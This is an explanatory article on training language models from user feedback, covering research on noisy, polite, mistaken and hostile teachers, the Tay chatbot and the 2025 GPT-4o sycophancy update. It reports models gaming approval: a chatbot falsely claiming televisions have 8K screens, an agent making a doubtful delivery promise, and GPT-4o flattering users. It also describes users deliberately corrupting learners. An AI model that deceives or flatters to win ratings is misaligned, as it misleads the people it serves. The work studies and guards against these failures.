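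One simulated user is a student who wants help with homework but doesn't want it to look AI-written. In one problem, Sara has to mow lawns to pay for a jacket and shoes. The agent correctly answers that she must mow ten times, but puts the answer in bold. The student might then ask for the same solution in plain sentences.

A judge, another copy of the model, reads the agent's reply and the student's message. It scores the reply +1 if the user has moved on or said thanks, −1 if she wants something redone or changed, and 0 if her reaction is unclear. The student's request means the reply gets −1. If the message contains anything that would have helped the agent, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Explain the solution in plain sentences, without bold text."

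The software then adds the hint to the student's original request and has the model reprocess its old reply without writing a new one. At each point in the reply, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens with and without the hint. This shows how the model would have written if it had known the hint from the start.

The table gives invented figures for the first token of the reply. For simplicity, the four tokens shown account for all the probability.

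| Possible first token | Without the hint | With the hint | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark that starts bold text | 60% | 10% | −0.60 |
| "The" | 20% | 50% | +0.18 |
| "Sara" | 15% | 30% | +0.10 |
| "So" | 5% | 10% | +0.03 |

If p is a token's probability without the hint and q its probability with it, the signal is

p × ln(q / p),

where the software limits the logarithm to between −1 and 1. Without that limit, the signal for the bold mark would be −1.08 instead of −0.60. Some hints change a token's probability enormously, and a few such tokens could otherwise dominate the training. Here the model becomes less likely to start with bold text and more likely to start with an ordinary word.

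The hint is unrelated to arithmetic, so it hardly changes the probability of the number "10" later in the reply, and the signal there is close to zero. The score of −1 applies to the whole reply, so it makes the correct number less probable along with the bold text. But many messages contain no usable hint, which leaves the score as the only signal. OpenClaw-RL therefore adds the two signals together. It updates the weights after every 16 examples, and the agent remains available during the updates.

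A badly worded hint can push the model towards text it would rarely write. The judge therefore writes up to three hints, and the software picks the one that least changes the model's list of likely next tokens. In a test with a larger model, picking a hint at random removed all the benefit of hints.

### Ten sessions or fifteen

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three simulated users. One, a student, disliked bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed comments on homework, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The agent passed once its first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions. The table shows the average number of sessions this took for each system, including two that store notes about the user without changing the model's weights.

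| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Its scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Its hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

OpenClaw-RL clearly beat the memory systems when users shared a model, but only tied with them on average when each user had a separate model. Results with separate models varied widely by user. The student needed 19.2 sessions with OpenClaw-RL but 13.4 with Mem0, while the teaching assistant needed 11.8 with OpenClaw-RL and at least 14.8 with stored notes.

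Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three users' goals are related. A simpler explanation is that a shared model gets lessons from three users at once, though it still needed fewer sessions in total, about 31 against 45 for three separate models. Sharing was also easy because each user asked for a different kind of work, so the model could infer from the request whose taste applied. Two students with opposite tastes would have been a harder test.

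The comparison depends on computing requirements as well as speed. OpenClaw-RL ran on eight graphics processors, whereas stored notes need no training but make every later request longer. Notes are also easier to delete than trained changes are to undo if the user was wrong. No run lasted more than 72 sessions, which is too few to show whether months of nightly updates would make the model forget other skills.

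### How much feedback real conversations contain

Unlike simulated users, who always react to a reply they dislike, real users may just leave. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for feedback in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages.

| Kind of message | Share, % |
|---|---|
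| First request in a conversation | 27.1 |
| New request | 40.4 |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5 |
| Another attempt without feedback | 4.8 |
| Praise | 1.3 |

Feedback seems plentiful, making up about a quarter of all messages and 83 per cent of what users write after the fifth turn. But the definition is broad and includes messages that only add a detail the user had left out. Praise is too rare for a system to rely on it to learn what it did well.

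In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the 34 that came from WildChat, they found feedback in more than 90 per cent of follow-up messages, compared with about 36 per cent by Jin and colleagues' count. The conversations in this small sample were unusually long, which explains part of the difference. Another part may be that programs overlook feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback that people had found, and 39 per cent of what it labelled as feedback was something else. A system that relies on such labels would therefore miss most of the feedback and learn from some messages that contain none.

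Even feedback that the program identifies correctly can mislead. Some users praised the model after it helped with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found a different problem with complaints. For requests that had led to complaints, they had a stronger model write two new answers, one using the complaint and the other using only the request. A reward model given both the request and the complaint preferred the answer that used the complaint 48 per cent of the time. When given only the original request, it preferred that answer 19 per cent of the time.

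A user who asks for labels on a chart's axes may want something that her first message didn't mention and that other people wouldn't want. Training a model to add such things unasked may make its answers worse for everyone else. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints in training improved a model's answers to short questions written by researchers, but not to longer and more complex requests from real users.

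### What training on these conversations achieved

Jin and colleagues had more success. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite replies according to users' feedback, then trained the same model to prefer the rewrites. The model also received a summary of what each user had liked in the past. OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, partly by how well they suited the user. Llama won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent afterwards.

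Most of that improvement didn't depend on what users had said. In a control, Llama wrote its new replies without seeing the feedback, and training on those replies raised its score to 46.3 per cent, a gain of 13.8 of the 19.5 points. The users' comments accounted for the other 5.7 points, a modest effect. Their value may have been greater than this suggests, because users had commented on ChatGPT's replies, which the researchers then replaced with Llama's, so some of the comments would no longer have fitted.

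Filtering the data with a reward model mattered more. The model discarded low-quality conversations and rewrites that were worse than the original. Without this filter, the gain in the users' test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The reward model had already learned from other people's preferences, so the method still relied on the kind of data it was meant to replace. In the fantasy game, by contrast, removing the lowest-scoring players' lines slightly reduced accuracy. Clumsy lines were still useful there because they are things a person would say, whereas a misguided complaint teaches the model to make a good answer worse.

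Shops have a more objective signal, because they know what people buy. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from Jingyan, an agent that recommends products on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They collected 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase (from 6,704 users) and 8,249 instances of usable feedback in conversation (from 6,019 users). Only 8 per cent of that feedback was explicit criticism. In two thirds of cases, the user added a requirement that the agent could have inferred. Another quarter were rejections without a reason, which could include leaving without buying.

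The model first learned to rank the product the user had bought as high as possible. It then learned from the conversations in much the same way as OpenClaw-RL, by comparing its token probabilities with and without knowledge of the user's reaction. Learning from purchases increased how often the model ranked the purchased product first, from 27 to 41 per cent of cases. The second stage added one percentage point to that figure and raised the share of complaints resolved by a new reply from 57 to 60 per cent.

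These tests used old logs, and no customer saw the new replies. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the feedback in the logs and also judged whether a reply had dealt with it. One published example suggests that it judged leniently. A customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day, and the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent promised same-day delivery, but two of its three suggestions had the same brand names as sets that the first reply had listed for the next day. DeepSeek-V3.2 counted the problem as solved, although the promise may have been false.

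### Millions of users or one

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used live reactions on a far larger scale. In September 2025 it described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which was then handling more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion or ignore it, and each reaction counts as a reward. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

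0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor released a version, collected reactions for up to two hours and trained the next one on them. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer useless ones to ignore.

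Pooling feedback from many users after release is still large-scale data collection, though the data arrive faster and cost less. As in RLHF, training averages each person's reactions with everyone else's. A general model benefits from learning from many people. When Jin and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, the one from 1,268 users gave better results than the one from ten users who had each talked a lot. A model that learned mainly from a few people would pick up more of their habits.

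Learning from one user is teaching in Turing's sense, because the teacher sees how the pupil responds to a correction and can adjust the next one. Of these systems, only OpenClaw-RL with a separate model for each user works this way, and it needed 15 sessions to learn a preference that fits in one sentence. A real student who dislikes bold text could just write that sentence in the assistant's settings. Training would be more useful for preferences that people recognise but can't describe, such as a taste for a certain kind of humour. Wang and colleagues' users had no such preferences, because a program had to be able to check every preference by counting words or looking for phrases such as "well done".

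## Experiments with mistaken, polite and uninformed teachers

The simulated users in the OpenClaw-RL tests always knew whether they had got what they wanted, and complained when they hadn't. Real users may mean no harm, but they often thank an assistant for trying, approve of work they can't check, or contradict what they said last week. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens to a small model that keeps training on such reactions. The study consisted of 127 runs, the longest covering a simulated year.

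### A model that trains every night

In most runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights worked as a shopping assistant. Each simulated day it received 30 requests, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and searched an online shop with 1,000 products. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night the software trained the model to imitate those attempts and approved ones from recent days. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

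The model also took a regular exam of 50 shopping tasks that it never practised. Its score, from 0 to 100, depended on how well its purchases matched the requests. The table shows the average score after 14 days for each way of choosing the lessons.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
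| The model's own judgement, with the user's comments | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

The stated verdict came from the program that played the user, so no model had to interpret it. It never accepted a failed attempt, but it accepted at most seven attempts in two weeks because this user praised only perfect purchases. Three of the five runs that used this verdict reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed below 20.

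Models that judged themselves did well at first and averaged 55 after a week. They then declined, probably because a model that mistakes a failure for a success trains on it and fails that way more often. Receiving the user's comments did not prevent the decline. In year-long runs, self-judging models that also received these comments peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished at 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes finished at 61.

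### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp next used a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reactions. This model received the request and the user's reply, but not the attempt. It stayed the same throughout a run, so the shopping model's mistakes could not spread to it. This worked fairly well when the simulated user reacted plainly. Four of five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, compared with an average of 16 for self-judging models.

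Kongsilp then retrained the reader on more varied reactions and made the users more realistic. Some now complained, some moved on without a word, and some gave up politely. The user who wanted loafers got nothing and wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reaction its top score, so the model trained on an attempt in which it had bought nothing. Three of the five runs fell to 3 or below after the first night and never recovered.

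A single lesson could do so much damage because the model learned from so few attempts, at most six on the first night in runs with a reader. In seven of the 20 such runs in the shop, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, 12 ended at 28 or above, and in the remaining one the model never learned anything.

A rough calculation shows how a modest error rate led some runs to collapse. An untrained model bought nothing in about 80 per cent of tasks, or 24 of the first day's 30, and the simulated user gave up after about half of those. The reader mistook 15.8 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, so twelve give-ups would produce about two false lessons, and the collapsed runs had between one and three.

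To reduce misreadings, Kongsilp had the reader first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. This lowered the misreadings to 1.0 per cent, or about one false lesson in every eight first nights. Four of the five runs with the revised reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the score with true outcomes. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night, and its score fell to zero.

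A larger reader might not solve the problem. Kongsilp trained the revised reader on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, which misclassified about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy remarks as approval, even though it had written them.

### Customers who could not see the result

The shopping user knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp also tested customer service, where the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database that the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and thanked the agent.

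The reader was right that this customer was satisfied, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by models with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent.

This could happen even when the customers were not badly informed. In a preliminary test on shop orders, the reader found approval after 50 per cent of successful conversations and 6 per cent of failed ones. The larger model completed only 11 per cent of these tasks at the start, so in 100 conversations it would receive about 5.5 approvals for successes and 5.3 for failures. Nearly half its lessons would be wrong, so a model that fails more often needs a teacher who approves a smaller share of failures.

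On airline tasks, the reader found approval after 30 per cent of failures and only 6 per cent of successes, so approval was a sign of failure. One likely reason is that refusing was the correct response to some of these requests, and customers seldom thank an agent for that.

A model can also learn to exploit what customers don't know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. The simulated customer judged some chatbots as soon as each conversation ended, and others only after finding out whether the product met its requirements. In one case, a customer wanted a television with an 8K screen, but none of the three on offer had one. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements falsely said that two of them did, while the one trained on delayed judgements correctly said that none did.

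The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. The purchase value in the table is −1 if the product failed to meet the buyer's requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
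| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings at the end of each chat would have found almost no difference between the two. The people tested the chatbots but did not train them, so the experiment confirms the harm to real users but does not show that real users' ratings would have caused it.

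### Too few lessons, or too many of one kind

Keeping failures out of the lessons was not enough for lasting improvement. Kongsilp extended the runs with the revised reader to 60 days. In the four runs that had not collapsed, at most 10 per cent of the lessons were failures, but scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. Models that learned from true outcomes stayed at about 62.

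Because clear approval was rare, these four models received about two lessons a day, while those that learned from true outcomes received about 20. It is uncertain whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline, since some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. To find out, Kongsilp suggests limiting a model to two verified lessons a day.

Real users may approve even less often. About 1 per cent of users' messages in WildChat contain praise, and *WildReward* (2026) reports figures that imply a similar share. At that rate, a model that carried out 30 tasks a day would get one clear approval about every three days.

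Lessons can also be correct but drawn too heavily from one kind of task. In customer service, even models that learned only from verified successes got worse overall. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, which they were initially best at. The larger model's success rate rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks, but fell from 11 to 6 per cent on shop orders and from 32 to 10 per cent on phone problems, which it never practised.

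This loss of earlier skills through new training is called forgetting. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights, so changing them for one task can worsen performance on another. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Kongsilp's models replayed their recent lessons, but this could not preserve skills the lessons had never covered.

The exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as chance. The decline on phone problems is more convincing, because it occurred in all six runs that learned from verified successes. It also suggests a risk for personal assistants. If a user mostly asks for help with email, nightly training could make the assistant better at email and worse at tasks the user needs only occasionally.

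### How far to trust these results

Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces almost nothing but failures to learn from. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61, and among self-judging models alone it was weak. The comparison of first nights is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level.

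The shopping score also measured a narrower skill than it appears to, because the models mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. Untrained models bought something in 19 per cent of exam tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they did so in 99 per cent, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed had stopped pressing the button. A few examples can probably teach or destroy such a simple habit more easily than they could a skill like explaining a contract.

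The models were tiny, and a larger one might judge its own work better. The comparison between judges was also slightly unfair, because models that learned from true outcomes did not get second attempts after a rejection, as the others did. The revised reader had an advantage with these users because its instructions included an example almost identical to the remark about the loafers.

All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and language models are not always good substitutes for people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions. In each comparison, one answer used stored information about the person. A language model with the same information predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6 per cent of the time.

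### How often people disagree, even with themselves

Politeness and hidden outcomes make a teacher too generous. Other errors in human judgements do not follow this pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human comparisons, are unreliable. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared answers to 300 requests agreed with one another nearly 80 per cent of the time, above the 60 to 75 per cent that the paper cites for comparison.

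Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreement between annotators comes from causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style, rather than error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends recording disagreements that reflect people's beliefs and experiences, and correcting only those caused by inattention or unclear instructions. An agent with a single teacher avoids much of this difficulty, because it doesn't have to reconcile one person's taste for short answers with another's for long ones.

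The agent still has to cope with a teacher who changes her mind. In the study of ChatGPT users, ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first found one answer much better (74 per cent) than when they had found it slightly better (59 per cent). Some who didn't repeat their choice may have called the second comparison a tie. If they all reversed their choice instead, 68 per cent is the agreement expected from people who answer wrongly a fifth of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

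In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20 per cent of the pairs from one data set and 36 per cent of those from another. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum score for harm to instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, but zero to a reworded version.

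The researchers argue that people often have no preference to report, or make one up on the spot. They classified 44 cases in which someone had given very different ratings to identical exchanges. In 25 of them, such as the greeting, people had little to form a preference about. In 14, people could reasonably judge the reply in different ways. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

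These inconsistencies do not average out. Less consistent people also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

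### How much error training can tolerate

A reward model can cope with many random errors. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but a share s of the labels are random. The data will then show a preference for A with probability

(1 − s)p + s/2.

If p is 90 per cent and half the labels are random, A still wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, but its lead in the reward model shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.85. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, accuracy was 84 per cent with clean labels, 76 per cent when half the labels were random and 53 per cent when all were.

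Errors do far more harm when they all favour the same kind of answer. Suppose answer B is wrong but sounds more confident than answer A, and half the judges can't check B and always choose it. If the other judges prefer A 90 per cent of the time, A wins only 45 per cent of all comparisons. The reward model then learns to score B higher, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

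Wrong answers also harm training on problems with checkable solutions. Several earlier studies had reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one such key and found that at least 16 per cent of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and repeated the experiment. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 1.5 per cent lower when a tenth of the answers were wrong and 9.8 per cent lower when all of them were. A model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the required format.

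The wrong answers had come from the model itself, so training rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. Models that judge their own answers have the same problem. With half the answers wrong, methods designed to correct for errors worked only about as well as ordinary training.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models trained on the original version were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

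Training on real users' reactions has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two older models to imitate replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Mistral-7B improved, but Vicuna-7B hardly changed on a test of short questions and did worse on a harder test based on real conversations.

### When a learner outdoes its teacher

A teacher's mistakes don't always limit what the learner can achieve. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and carelessly gets one in five wrong. A learner that picks up the general difference between the two will disagree with the teacher mainly about those mistakes, and will be right. But if the teacher counts every sarcastic review as positive, the learner can learn that rule as easily as the correct one.

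In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about GPT-2's level. When the training method also gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 often performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to what a dialogue agent's teacher would want it to learn.

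Later theory helps explain when the effect occurs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is more likely if the student learns the teacher's average answer, in which individual slips cancel out, and that a larger student can do this better. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that, in simple networks with plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's errors early in training but could lose the benefit if training went on too long.

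Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If a teacher scores 60, a student trained on its labels scores 65, and the same student would score 80 with correct labels, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between 60 and 80. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two people spent a week tuning known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat preferences, using a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days looking for better methods and recovered 97 per cent.

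The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, which probably made their methods fit this test too closely. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, but produced no significant improvement when researchers tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

Several of the agents' methods worked by giving less weight to doubtful labels. One found a distinction the student already made internally between better and worse answers, and gave almost no weight to the teacher's labels that conflicted with it. This helps with general knowledge, which the student may have from pretraining. It would be risky with personal preferences, because a user's unusual but sincere preference would look just like a mistake.

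### Abstaining, checking and asking again

The simplest protection is to learn nothing from a doubtful reaction. Kongsilp's revised reader did this and prevented most of the early collapses, but it recognised only 59 per cent of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70 per cent, and the surviving models learned from only 10 to 13 per cent of their successful attempts.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more precise way to abstain. A small network learns from examples with known answers to predict when a weak teacher's label is right, and the student trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be right. But the network bases its predictions on the teacher model's internal calculations. It can't read a human teacher's, so it would have to rely on outward signs, such as how strongly the person states a preference.

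Abstaining also can't help when a satisfied customer is wrong, because her approval is clear. Only a check on the outcome can detect that error. In customer service, the software could compare the database with the request before learning from a conversation. Where no such check exists, Kongsilp suggests watching what users do later, since a person who politely accepted a bad purchase may still return it. Nobody has tested this over a long run. Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate outcomes. They argue that this works even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot gains nothing from raising a customer's hopes if the outcome doesn't depend on what it said.

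A system can also ask the same question twice and keep the answer only if both responses agree. If each response is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, repeating 100 comparisons leaves 68 answers, about four of them wrong. This cuts the error rate from 20 to 6 per cent but requires 200 judgements from the teacher. A reward model can be trained despite random errors, so 200 different comparisons would usually be a better use of her time. Repetition is worthwhile when a model learns from only a handful of lessons a night, because one false lesson can ruin it.

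Asking a customer for feedback again can help if she has learned something in the meantime. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers' average rating of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once they knew what they had bought. Asking again doesn't help if the customer still mistakenly believes that the agent cancelled her flights.

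## Users who reward flattery or mislead on purpose

The customer who thanked an agent for cancelling flights it had not cancelled made an honest mistake. Some users, however, deliberately try to teach a system bad behaviour, and many more reward it for telling them what they like to hear. Hostile users embarrassed Microsoft in 2016, and users' preference for flattery caught OpenAI off guard in 2025.

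### What happened to Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Microsoft said on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and planned to record its conversations so that it could adapt its speech to each person. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. By then it had gained over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

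Microsoft's explanation changed. Its first statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), attributed Tay's replies to learning. Microsoft then accused some users of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", as Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported. In its fullest account, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but had overlooked a vulnerability that the attackers exploited. It did not name the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned.

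It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a chatbot that the public corrupted in a day. Users got many of the worst tweets by telling Tay to repeat a sentence, which requires no learning. The machine-learning blogger Smerity found that many of its most notorious replies were nearly exact copies of older posts, so part of the fault lay in the original training data. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) takes the opposite view, that Tay absorbed the attackers' language and then used it unprompted. To settle the matter, someone would have to show that Tay insulted strangers in words it had picked up from other users that day, not from its training data.

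Tay is therefore weak evidence about learning, but good evidence that a public chatbot can attract organised abuse within hours. Microsoft had not expected this, partly because its similar chatbot XiaoIce was already popular with about 40 million people in China. Tay's case has little relevance to someone teaching a private agent, unless other people can also talk to it.

### Separating helpers from trolls

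A system that learns from the public needs a way to decide whom to believe. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) compared several. Their learner, a pretrained network with 128 million weights, had to tell safe messages from abusive ones. It trained on 200 real messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe, about ten per user. The correct labels were already known to the researchers. Half the simulated users were helpers, who always gave the right label, and half were trolls.

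To find bad labels, the software splits the data into parts. It trains a checker on all the parts but one, then compares the checker's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. It can then discard every label that doesn't match the prediction, or all the labels from any user with too many mismatches, or both.

The table shows the error rate of the final learner on correctly labelled messages, averaged over safe and unsafe ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

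| Method | No trolls, % | Trolls flip 80% of labels, % | Trolls call everything safe, % | Trolls send only disguised abuse and call it safe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 4 | 31 | 21 | 21 |
| Discard disputed labels | 5 | 19 | 20 | 31 |
| Discard suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| Discard both | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Perfect removal, using the answer key | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

A user's record helps because one disputed label is weak evidence that the user is a troll. Suppose the checker is right 70 per cent of the time. It will dispute 30 per cent of a helper's labels and 62 per cent of the labels from a troll who flips four in five. If the software excludes anyone with disputes on at least five of ten labels, it will catch 87 per cent of such trolls and wrongly exclude 15 per cent of helpers. Excluding users also discards the correct labels that trolls sometimes give, which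 is probably why this method worked best with a looser limit and a second check on individual labels.

Every method made things worse when the trolls sent only disguised abuse and labelled it safe. The checker learned from the same data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. This resembles the case of the user with a false belief about her employer's price cap, except that here many people give the same wrong answer on purpose.

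The researchers also tested a method that scores each message partly by its sender's other messages. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, it was better at identifying the poor ones than a method that scored each message alone. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the result or test whether errors would build up over many rounds of learning.

These defences depend on having honest users to compare the others with. An agent with one teacher has no other labels to compare with hers, so the defences can't detect a falsehood she teaches consistently. Her record could still help to spot slips, for example if she often takes back corrections she makes late at night.

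### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. According to the later account, OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had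 looked beneficial alone. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal that had gone wrong in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

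By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously, offer some updates to volunteers first, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

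### How approval teaches flattery

A learner trained on approval learns whatever earns approval. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The developer's main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w, the total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs.

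When users' thumbs ratings carry 25 per cent of the weight, the honest answer beats the flattering one by 0.73 to 0.60. The flattering answer overtakes it at about 43 per cent, and leads by 0.70 to 0.65 at 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and OpenAI gave no weights in either account, but they show how two changes that each add 25 percentage points could pass a test separately and still make the flattering answer win when combined. This is the same over-optimisation that produced empty answers in experiments with weak judges, except that the imperfect measure here is the user's rating.

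An agent that learns only from its owner's reactions, as OpenClaw-RL does, is at the far end of this scale, with w equal to 1. Neither a developer's signal nor disagreement from other users limits the effect of her scores. An attentive teacher can protect herself by changing those scores. If she consistently gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, the same training makes the agent more honest. This is hard to do because flattery works best when the person doesn't recognise it. One easy check is to present the same plan in two separate conversations, once as her own and once as a rival's, and see whether the verdict changes.

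### Models that singled out the users who rewarded them

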